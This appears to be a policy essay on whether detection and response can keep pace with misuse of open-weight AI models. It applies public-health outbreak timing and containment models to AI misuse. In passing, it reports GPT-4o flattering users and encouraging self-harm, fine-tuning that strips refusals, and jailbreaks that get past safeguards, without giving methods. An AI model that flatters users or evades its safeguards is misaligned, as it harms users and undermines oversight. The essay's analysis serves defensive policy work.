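# Can detection and response keep pace with misuse of open AI models?

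## Public model weights and the plan to monitor and respond

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot or an image generator, consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these weights, often billions of them, until the model's outputs fit the training examples. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

Users of a closed model never receive its weights. They send a query to the provider's service, and the provider's computers run the model and return an answer. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT as examples. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. Some developers also publish the training data and the code that produced the weights, which makes a model fully open source. This matters little for misuse, since the weights alone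 are enough to run and change a model.

A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use it or take it back. Under the monitor-and-respond strategy, governments still leave release unrestricted, collect evidence of harm and act when harm appears. US government advisers recommended this strategy in 2024.

### What a download allows

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) describes the properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. More people can access open-weight models, and users can run them on their own machines, so a hospital can apply a model to patient records without sending the records to anyone. Users can also customize them far more freely. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples, and it works equally well to improve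 a model's command of a language or to remove its refusals. The result is a derivative model, which its maker may share or keep private.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) noted in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can ship a filter for harmful requests alongside the weights, but a user can trivially switch it off. Safeguards trained into the model itself are harder to remove, though enough fine-tuning will undo them. People have already made thousands of derivative text models specifically to disable these safeguards.

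A closed provider can do much more. It can check who its customers are, log their requests, look for patterns of misuse, suspend accounts, patch the model and, as a last resort, withdraw it. Withdrawal can be fast. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and disabled both for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive.

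The order was also imprecise. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that everyone lost access because Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time. The company also disputed that the flaw behind the order justified a recall. Closed access does not prevent misuse either. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards that works across the board. It therefore also relies on monitoring and response, which it can do because it can see how the model is used and stop that use. It kept customer data from Fable for 30 days so that it could find successful attacks and shut them down.

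### Why nobody can recall a released model

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers, the company could restore the previous version for all users at once, and it did. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If it had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked Hugging Face to take down the old one. But copies already downloaded would have kept working, and users who liked the fault would have had no reason to replace them.

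A takedown makes a model harder to find, but users can still pass the weights directly to each other through file-sharing networks, even if the developer objects. Restrictions on who may download a model have also worked poorly. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 as an example.

Monitoring is weak for the same reason, but not impossible. Many people run open-weight models on rented computers, and companies that specialize in hosting such models know which ones their customers use. Developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with those companies. Neither can see use on a personal computer or a privately owned cluster.

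The two camps agree on all of this. In July 2026 many technology companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed an open letter defending open-weight models, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse."

### The strategy as NTIA stated it

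In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, invited public comment and received 332 submissions. It published its conclusions on July 30, 2024, in the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*.

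NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers three approaches for the government: restricting the availability of weights, continuing to evaluate the models in circulation while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose the second and kept open the option of restricting certain classes of models later.

Under the plan in NTIA's *Recommendations*, the government would first collect evidence through audits, research and a standing portfolio of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose indicators that give early warning, set a threshold for each indicator, and prepare possible responses. An indicator might be technical, such as the ability of AI agents to manipulate the external environment, or social, such as the availability of a physical material that someone could combine with AI to create a threat.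 Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds and act once the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits.

The possible responses fall into two groups. The first restricts the weights, by licensing releases or forbidding them. NTIA acknowledged that this works only in advance, because once a capability appears in an open-weight model, it may be impossible to remove it from circulation entirely. The second leaves the weights alone and addresses the harm downstream, through better moderation on online platforms, better filters against targeted phishing emails, controls on dangerous physical materials, and support for victims. These downstream measures are nearly the only options for a model that is already public, though restrictions can still prevent the next release.

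NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, so much of its recommendation was to build that capacity. It also conceded that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after someone had developed or released the models. Its partial remedy was to monitor closed models, which tend to gain a capability first, and to use the time before open-weight models catch up.

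### What became of the recommendation

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded the order that had commissioned the report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that endorsed open-weight models. FedScoop quoted its argument that such models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value." Under the plan, the choice between an open and a closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer," as quoted in McDermott's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”*. The plan also changed NTIA's role to convening meetings that would help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models, according to Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*.

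Security concerns returned in 2026, mostly about hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Developers of the most capable models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider group of trusted partners receives them. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

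Open-weight models appear to be exempt from the White House's AI vetting policy. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption in August, citing three people familiar with the policy. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that an exempt model might still face review later if its capabilities made a breakthrough. The exemption is hard to confirm because the White House has kept the framework from the public, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models covered among the unknowns.

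So the permissive half of NTIA's recommendation still stands. Washington has limited the use of Chinese open-weight models through measures such as procurement bans, but it has not imposed a blanket ban even on these, as *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted in October. Industry does not consider the matter settled. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on December 2 that the Business Software Alliance was lobbying to keep open-weight models available.

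The monitoring half of the plan has fared worse. Executive Order 14409 contains parts of it. The capability tests could give early warning, and the order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, which would make attacks less effective whichever model the attacker used. But the order doesn't set up anything like NTIA's portfolio of risks with indicators and thresholds, and its tests cover only cyber capabilities. Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury, which leads on the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested funds for it for 2027. Current US policy looks closer to NTIA's third option, accepting or promoting openness, than to the one NTIA chose.

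### The case for releasing first

Supporters of the strategy start with the benefits, which begin as soon as the weights are released. Open-weight models let people outside a handful of companies build products, set the rules for a model's behavior, and study how it works. Kapoor and colleagues also list weaker market concentration and greater transparency, with some caveats. For example, research into where a model's biases come from requires the training data as well as the weights. The signatories of the Microsoft letter add that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses, and that open-weight models give many defenders this access. A ban would give up all these benefits immediately to avoid harms of unknown size.

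The relevant measure of those harms is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. A swindler who wants to write fraudulent emails in a language he speaks badly can already use a translation site, copy old scams from the web, or give a closed model an innocent-sounding request. Suppose such swindlers defraud 1,000 people a month before an open-weight model comes out and 1,050 a month afterward, with nothing else having changed. The marginal risk is the 50 extra victims a month, even if every swindler now uses the new model for every email. But a model that supplied one missing step toward a weapon, a step that no search engine or closed model would reveal, could carry a large marginal risk even if only one person ever misused it.

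By this standard, the evidence in 2024 was thin. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to justify restrictions or to show that they would never be appropriate. It added that a ban would prevent the experience that might produce better evidence. Later models could still be restricted, so waiting seemed to rule out few options.

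Both findings date from 2024, and developers of closed models have since reported that their systems are approaching critical risk thresholds, as Casper and colleagues noted. We can infer little about today's strong models from a lack of evidence about small ones in 2024. Marginal risk is also an unreliable guide when applied one release at a time, because each new open-weight model becomes part of the baseline for the next. A series of releases could therefore add a great deal of risk even if each one adds little.

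### The case against

Critics mainly object that, under this strategy, the evidence that would justify withholding a model comes from the harm it does, after its weights are already public. Later models can still be restricted, but that does nothing about the capability already in circulation.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of this argument in a July 2026 statement. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he holds that open models may carry a higher risk than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are so hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights. He also doubts that broad access favors defenders. In biology, he fears that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building a defense would take years even in the best case. He calls for mandatory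 safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar but tiered approach, in which the degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment. It also finds that developers have no common standard for when to release a model openly. Özcan argues in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that each new release is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public" until such standards exist.

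Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledges the accusation that his company wants to hobble cheaper rivals. Many signatories of the industry letter build on open-weight models or sell the chips and computing power to run them. Amodei also concedes that testing before release would have to be global, including China, to be effective. If a capable developer anywhere declines to test its model and releases the weights, everyone else has to rely on monitoring and response. The quality of the response therefore matters even to people who would rather not depend on it.

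### Which delays, and how much capacity

The disagreement is about what happens between a release and an effective response. Releasing first may be a reasonable bet if responders notice a new form of misuse early and have measures that work while the weights still circulate, but it is a bad one if the damage is complete before anyone notices. NTIA asked for a government able to respond "quickly," but the speed required must differ between a fake nude image, a break-in at a company and an engineered pathogen.

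Public health officials have long worked on a similar problem. They cannot recall a virus, they learn of infections late and only from patients who reach a doctor, and they have a limited number of people to send. They have developed ways to measure their delays, such as the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven more to complete the first response. Epidemiologists have also worked out when a late response can still stop an outbreak, which depends on how fast the disease spreads and how much of that spread happens before symptoms appear. These quantities have counterparts in the misuse of AI models, at least where a harmful model or practice passes from person to person. How long are the delays in responding to AI misuse now, how many cases can responders handle, and for which harms would that speed and capacity be enough?

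## Measuring the time from first misuse to response

Before COVID-19, international assessments of a country's readiness for outbreaks mostly checked whether it had capacities such as laboratories, trained staff and a reporting system. They gave little idea of how fast these worked in a real outbreak. In 2021 Frieden and colleagues, from the health organization Resolve to Save Lives, proposed timing real outbreaks against a common standard, the 7-1-7 target. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization has since adopted the target in its program of work and that about 20 countries have joined an alliance to apply it.

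The same method can measure how long each stage takes between the first misuse of an open-weight model and the response, although some of the dates are much harder to establish.

### The four dates of an outbreak

Timing starts at emergence, which *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) defines in two ways. If a disease is not normally present in a country, emergence is the day the first patient linked to the outbreak developed symptoms, so a single case of Ebola can be enough. If a disease is always present, as malaria is in some countries, one more case means little, so emergence is the day the number of cases rose above its usual level by an amount that officials fixed in advance.

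Detection is the day anyone first records the event in any system. Notification is the day a public health authority responsible for acting on it first receives a report. The last date is the day responders complete the last of seven early actions:

- sending investigators
- assessing how many people are ill, how badly, and who is at risk
- confirming the cause in a laboratory
- starting treatment and infection control in health facilities
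- starting countermeasures in the community
- starting to inform the public
- setting up coordination

At most 7 days may pass between the first and second of these dates, 1 day between the second and third, and 7 days between the third and fourth. Several of the early actions only have to begin, so when the early response counts as complete, the response is still running and the outbreak may be far from over.

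A cholera outbreak in Uganda is a good example of the method. On January 21, 2024, a family of 14 asylum seekers crossed the border from South Sudan, and within hours 13 of them had diarrhea and vomiting. A clinician near the reception center immediately suspected cholera, and the district surveillance team sent an alert the same day. By the fifth day every part of the response was running. In *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, Ssemanda, Kibwika and colleagues (2024) scored the outbreak at 1 day for detection, 1 for notification and 5 for response. They credit health workers who had recently been trained on cholera and knew about the outbreak across the border, but note that this outbreak was small and caused no secondary cases.

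The family had probably caught cholera about four days earlier, when they left a refugee settlement in South Sudan. The measured time excludes those days because it starts when symptoms appear.

### How often countries meet the target

Bochner and colleagues timed 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda from 2018 to 2022. Median times were 6 days for detection, 0 days for notification and 8 days for completing an early response. These medians are close to the target, but only 11 of the 41 events (27%) met all three parts of it, and 46% missed the detection part. Some events were much slower than the medians, including one that went undetected for 157 days.

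Whether detection or response took longer depended on the disease. Health workers noticed foodborne and waterborne outbreaks after a median of 1 day, but responders then needed 17 days to complete the early actions. For diseases carried by insects and ticks, such as dengue, detection took 38 days and the response 4. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Officials chose events that represented their countries' risks and had usable data, so the 27% may not reflect the countries' usual performance.

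Thailand has done better, and on a much larger sample. Watakulsin and colleagues assessed 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025 and found that 50% met the full target. The medians were 0, 0 and 2 days. The other half of the events missed at least one deadline, even though Thailand has village health volunteers across the country and a law that requires the most dangerous diseases to be reported within three hours.

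Speed also depends on how much responders have to sift. South Sudan's warning system received 414,057 alerts between August 2023 and July 2025. Officials verified 7% of them and confirmed nine outbreaks, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* (Lako, Thon and colleagues, 2026). That is about one outbreak for every 46,000 alerts, and more than 500 alerts a day in a country where many health posts are vacant. The other alerts were not all false, since the system also covers events such as pollution and fatal accidents, but someone still had to deal with them. An agency that watched for AI misuse might likewise exhaust its staff if it followed up every weak signal, but it would detect new misuse later if it waited for strong ones.

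South Sudan's records also show that dates are easy to lose. For the decade before the country adopted 7-1-7, officials could find usable dates for only 9 of 25 outbreaks and complete dates for only 2. Afterward, they had usable dates for all 9 outbreaks and complete dates for 7. An agency that wants to time its response to AI misuse would need to start recording these dates before a serious case occurs.

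All three of these studies measure delays only for outbreaks that somebody noticed. An undetected outbreak has no detection date and is left out of the median, so the true delays are longer than the published ones. This problem matters more for AI because most misuse on private computers could go undetected.

### The same dates for an open-weight model

If a criminal uses a modified model for a new kind of attack, emergence is the first case. Fake nude images and phishing emails already appear every day, so for them emergence has to mean a rise above a threshold. NTIA's proposed indicators and thresholds could have served this purpose. Without them, there is no agreed baseline. Incident databases are a poor substitute because they often record cases late.

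The measured lag also depends on when the clock starts. The first use of a model for a harmful purpose corresponds to infection, and the first visible harm corresponds to symptoms. For AI misuse it makes more sense to start at first use, because an attacker may work with a model for months before hurting anyone, and the provider of a closed model would have a chance to catch him during that time. This choice makes AI detection lags look longer than those in the health studies, so any comparison between the two should adjust for it.

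Misuse should also count as detected only once someone able to raise the alarm recognizes it. A mail server logs a phishing email the second it arrives, but logging it doesn't alert anyone.

A health worker who suspects cholera knows whom to call, but the right contact for AI misuse depends on the harm: the police for extortion, a cybersecurity agency for an attack on infrastructure, or a health agency for a suspicious illness. Several agencies may need to know, and each may assume that another is in charge. The seven early actions apply fairly well to AI misuse, although responders would have to agree beforehand on what counts as completing each one.

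Laboratory confirmation is the step that applies least well to AI misuse. A laboratory can find the cholera bacterium in a stool sample, but a phishing email may contain nothing that identifies the model that wrote it. Attribution, which means identifying the model and the actor behind an incident, should therefore be a separate step. Responders can often begin without it, for example by shutting down a fake website before they know who built it or with what software. But until investigators complete this step, nobody can say whether an open-weight release added to the harm, which a government would want to know before restricting the next release.

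The table applies these definitions. Its last column contains an invented case.

| Milestone | Meaning for an open-weight model | Can anyone date it? | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | First use for a new form of misuse, or the day a familiar form passes a set threshold | Rarely, if the use is private | Day 0 |
| Detection | A victim, company, platform, hospital or official recognizes the misuse | Usually | Day 33 (target: within 7 days) |
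| Notification | A body responsible for acting receives a report | Yes, from its records | Day 35 (took 2 days; target 1) |
| Completed first response | Responders have investigated, estimated the harm, confirmed the method, helped victims, begun countermeasures, warned likely targets and agreed who leads | Yes, if they defined the actions beforehand | Day 41 (took 6 days; target 7) |
| Attribution | Investigators establish the model and the actor | Only if they succeed | Day 120 (no target) |

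In this hypothetical case, a criminal downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to imitate emails between employees of electricity companies. On day 0 he starts writing messages on his own computer. On day 5 he sends the first ones, and an engineer types a password into a fake login page. Four weeks later, a security team at another company notices that several employees have reported the same page and realizes that this is a campaign. The team spends two days checking before it calls the national cybersecurity agency. The agency completes its response within six days, including having the page taken down, warning other electricity companies and helping the victims replace stolen passwords.

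The agency met its response target, but the case took 41 days from first use to completed response, and 33 of those days passed before anyone recognized the campaign. Halving the agency's response time would have shortened the case by three days, while halving the time the companies took to notice the campaign would have shortened it by more than 16.

The agency would not know most of this at the time. On day 41, the earliest date it could find would be day 5, from the mail servers, so it would record a detection lag of 28 days. Day 0 would become known only on day 120, when the police seized the criminal's computer and found the modified model with its file dates. If they had never found him, the start of the misuse could only be placed somewhere between the model's release and the first known attack. If the model had been public for a year, that range would be too wide to be very useful.

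### Legal deadlines for reporting

Lawmakers have concentrated on notification. In the EU, the notification deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to meet binding duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers the most advanced general-purpose models and sets deadlines according to the harm. The binding duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also request that a developer recall a model, which would do little once the weights are public. Enforcement began on schedule, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency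 requirements* (2026).

Two US states have their own reporting rules. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), and requires developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (State of California, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline (New York State Senate, *§ 1422. Reporting*, 2026). The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments with lawmakers, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

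*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a faster system. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a "national security case," a structured argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if nobody came to harm. The developer would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause and order developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega modeled the proposal on US rules for nuclear plants, aviation and laboratories, some of which set the same 24-hour limit.

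| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-1-7 notification target | 1 day | Someone records the outbreak | Public health standard |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Voluntary code; underlying duties in force |
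| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer discovers the incident | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred (for the 24-hour limit, discovers the danger) | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | The developer discovers the incident | Proposal |

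California's ordinary deadline is as long as the 7-1-7 sequence from emergence to completed response. Only the emergency clauses and Ortega's proposal match the public health standard for notification.

A shorter deadline might not help much, though. Notification was the fastest step in all three health studies, with a median of 0 days. Health workers have established reporting channels and little reason to hide an outbreak. AI companies may have more to lose by reporting, so a legal duty to report is still worth having. But none of these rules limits the time before discovery, so a developer that takes a year to learn of an incident and reports it the next day has met every deadline in the table.

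### When the developer sees nothing

For a closed model, the developer's discovery of the misuse is a sensible starting point. Ortega illustrates the proposal with a phishing campaign against employees of the electricity grid, much like the hypothetical attack above, except that the attacker uses a closed model through the provider's service. The provider discovers the misuse, examines the attacker's queries, cuts off his access and calls the agency six hours later with information about his identity. The agency warns the grid operator before the attack takes place. Investigators later receive the complete log and find how the attacker got past the safeguards. If the attacker had used a downloaded model, the developer could not have examined his queries or cut off his access.

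The state laws cover developers of open-weight models. In SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. The New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) uses the same wording. Both laws apply to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. The definition counts the computing power that the person used, so it appears to leave out someone who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it using little computing power. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models.

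Most misuse would also fall below the threshold for harm. With a few exceptions, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights, an incident counts only if it results from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The invented phishing campaign would not qualify, because a person was directing it and the damage was far smaller.

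The EU code comes closest to covering developers who can't see how their models are used. Its signatories agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and people who modify their models to report problems. They may give an approximate date if they don't know when an incident began. These are the most useful existing duties for open-weight models because they don't depend on logs. However, the clock starts only when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its own model was involved. In the hypothetical case, that could be day 120, almost three months after the cybersecurity agency heard about the attack.

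Other people will often know about misuse before the developer does. Both state laws let members of the public report a critical incident but require only the developer to do so, and officials can choose whether to review public reports. An electricity company may have to report a break-in under separate cybersecurity rules, but it may have no information about the model. Ortega leaves open-weight models to future research and suggests in a footnote that the company hosting the model could notify the government. That could work for models on rented computers. If the model runs on the attacker's own machine, the first person able to report anything is probably the victim, who may not know that AI was involved.

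## When a delayed response can still contain misuse

In the hypothetical phishing campaign, 41 days passed between the criminal's first use of the model and the completed response. If he keeps the modified model to himself, the damage is limited to what one person can do in that time. If he shares it in the first week, and the recipients share it too, the agency could face many more campaigns by the time it has dealt with his.

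Simple epidemiological models show when a late response can still stop this kind of spread. Nobody has measured the necessary quantities for the misuse of open-weight models, so the misuse figures in the worked examples are only illustrations.

### Growth during the delay

Suppose we count each person or group that starts using a model for a particular kind of misuse as one case. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. Epidemiologists write R0 for its value at the start, before anyone responds or becomes immune. If R0 is above 1, the number of cases doubles at regular intervals until few people remain who could take up the misuse. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* (Biggerstaff, Cowling and colleagues, 2020) collected estimates from the first 60 days of the COVID-19 epidemic, when daily cases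 doubled every 2.3 to 7.4 days.

Responders who only just meet the 7-1-7 target complete an early response 15 days after a form of misuse emerges. If the misuse starts with 10 offenders and their number doubles every 10 days, there will be about 28 offenders by then, 80 after 30 days and 640 after 60 days.

At this rate, the phishing method would have spread 17-fold in 41 days. Halving the agency's six-day response time would reduce that to 14-fold, and halving the 33 days before anyone recognized the campaign would reduce it to less than 6-fold.

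The doubling time depends on R0 and on the generation time, which is the average time between one infection and the infections it causes. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, give this approximation:

doubling time ≈ 0.69 × generation time / (R0 − 1)

A doubling time of 10 days could therefore mean that each offender brings in three others after an average of 29 days, or that each brings in 1.5 others after about a week. The two would look the same to an agency that only counted cases. But to stop the growth, a response would have to prevent two thirds of the spread if R0 is 3 and only one third if R0 is 1.5.

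### The containment condition

Fraser and colleagues wanted to know why health officials had been able to stop the 2003 SARS outbreak without a vaccine. The officials had isolated people with symptoms and traced their contacts, which can only prevent infections that would have happened after a patient became recognizable. So the outcome depends on both R0 and the early-transmission share, θ, which is the fraction of spread that happens before patients become recognizable.

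We can work out the remaining R in two steps. Each case causes R0 × θ new cases before anyone recognizes it, and the response to that case comes too late to prevent these. It would go on to cause R0 × (1 − θ) more. If the response prevents a share ε of this later spread, a share of 1 − ε still happens. Adding the two parts gives:

R = R0 × [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)]

Misuse is contained when R, the number of others each offender brings in, stays below 1. Suppose each offender would bring in three others without a response, and the response prevents 90% of the spread that would come after the misuse is recognized. If 20% of the spread would come before recognition, each offender brings in 0.6 others before it and 0.24 after, so R is 0.84 and the misuse dies out. If 40% would come before recognition, the figures are 1.2 and 0.18, so R is 1.38 and the misuse keeps growing even though the response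 is the same.

A better response would not contain misuse in the 40% case, because each offender would still bring in 1.2 others before anyone recognized him, even if responders prevented all later spread. A perfect response to recognized cases fails whenever θ is greater than 1/R0, which is one third when R0 is 3. *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* (Scarabel, Pellis and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same limit applies however responders find cases, as long as θ covers all spread before isolation.

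Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four diseases:

| Disease | R0 | Early-transmission share (θ) | Predicted result of isolating patients and tracing contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong | Below 11% | Effective isolation is enough by itself |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | Control needs both measures |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 30–50% | Very hard to control even if both are 90% effective |
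| HIV | Above 1, up to about 5 | Above 80% | Little effect on the early epidemic |

HIV spreads less readily than smallpox but is much harder to contain with a delayed response, because people can pass it on for years before they become ill. An open-weight model that a few people quietly share could likewise be harder to contain than one that spreads quickly in public.

### What a delay does to the early share

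Patients rarely isolate the moment they feel ill, and any delay gives them more time to infect others. Fraser and colleagues count all spread before isolation in θ, so any delay raises it. In the COVID-19 figures that Scarabel and colleagues used, about 45% of transmission happened before symptoms, and a two-day delay in diagnosis raised the share before diagnosis to about 75%. They set R0 at 2.5, which puts the limit on θ at 40%, so even diagnosis at the first symptoms would not have controlled the outbreak without other measures.

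For AI misuse, delays in detection, notification and response all add to θ in the same way. Whether 15 days is fast enough therefore depends on the generation time. Most of the spread is still preventable on day 15 if offenders typically pass a method on after a month, but almost none of it is preventable by then if a modified model gets most of its downloads in the first weekend.

The early share can also mislead people who measure it after a response has begun. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* (Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski, 2020) found that the average time from first symptoms to hospital fell from about 6.5 days to 2 days in January 2020. Faster isolation prevents later infections but not early ones, so the early ones make up a larger share of the total. In the paper's model, halving the time to hospital raises an early share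 from 10% to 18%. An agency that found most sharing of a model happening before takedown might conclude that takedowns were useless, even though they had prevented later sharing. The limit of 1/R0 applies to the early share before the response has changed it.

Even when a response brings R just below 1, many more cases can follow. At an R of 0.84, 1,000 existing cases lead to another 5,250 before the spread ends. If cases grow eightfold before the response starts, the final total is about eight times as large as it would have been without the delay, even if the response works equally well.

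When isolation alone is not enough, health officials can trace the people a patient has met and quarantine them before they infect others. A hosting site with download records could trace who received a harmful model, and police who seize an offender's computer may find the people he sent the model to. File-sharing networks and private messages leave far fewer records to trace. Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek (2006) concluded in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* that tracing can tolerate some delay for smallpox and SARS. For influenza, tracing barely works even when immediate, and it stops working if each step takes a tenth of the average time to detection. They also found that tracing backward, from a patient to whoever infected him, can help find the few people who infect many others.

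### When cases outnumber responders

The containment formula assumes that responders deal with every case they recognize. Suppose instead, again for illustration, that an agency receives a steady 50 cases a week and can close 40. The backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 520 after a year. A case that arrives then waits 13 weeks, even if the agency works on each case as fast as before. Contagious misuse would make the backlog grow faster, because offenders could keep recruiting during those 13 weeks. The wait raises θ, which raises R and brings in more cases.

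Shortages can also leave some cases unanswered. In the earlier example, R was 0.84 when responders prevented 90% of later spread. If they reach only four out of five cases, they prevent 72% of it, and R rises to 1.27. Misuse that had been under control would then start to grow, even if the model and the offenders stayed the same.

Scarabel and colleagues simulated a similar loss of control. In their model, tracing and diagnosis together kept an epidemic with an R0 of 1.5 in decline. When officials paused tracing for 30 days, the epidemic declined again once they restarted. After a 50-day pause, cases exceeded their capacity, and tracing could not regain control. An agency that handles AI misuse could have the same problem if an unrelated emergency took its staff away for several weeks.

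Hiring more people gains little time once cases grow exponentially. If an agency receives 5 cases a week and the number doubles every 10 days, it reaches a capacity of 40 a week after 30 days. Doubling the capacity to 80 gains just 10 more days. Responding takes much less work while there are few cases. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a review of earlier studies, describes simulations by Hellewell that started with 5, 20 or 40 cases. The chance of controlling the outbreak fell as the initial number rose.

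The effort some measures require depends less on the number of cases. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) gives mask wearing and limits on large gatherings as examples. Because these measures apply to everyone, nobody has to find each infected person, but they also burden society more. The closest equivalent in AI misuse is a spam filter that blocks a new kind of phishing email for all users, and it may be much less burdensome than a lockdown. If such a measure exists, a small agency can handle a large outbreak.

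### What spreads when people misuse a model

To use R at all, we have to decide what counts as passing something on. For open-weight models there are at least three candidates.

Only one person has to fine-tune a derivative model, and as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, a single modification can put a model with compromised safeguards in the hands of many users. The framework adds that the largest models still require expensive hardware and expertise, which concentrates their misuse among well-resourced actors.

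A method can spread without any model file, whether it is a fine-tuning recipe, a set of prompts or a procedure for running a scam. Taking down a derivative model does not stop people from using a method that works equally well with another model.

Someone with the right hardware might also run a modified model as a paid service for customers who never download anything. Those customers might recruit others, but they all depend on one operator, so shutting down the service stops all of them at once, at least until a competitor appears.

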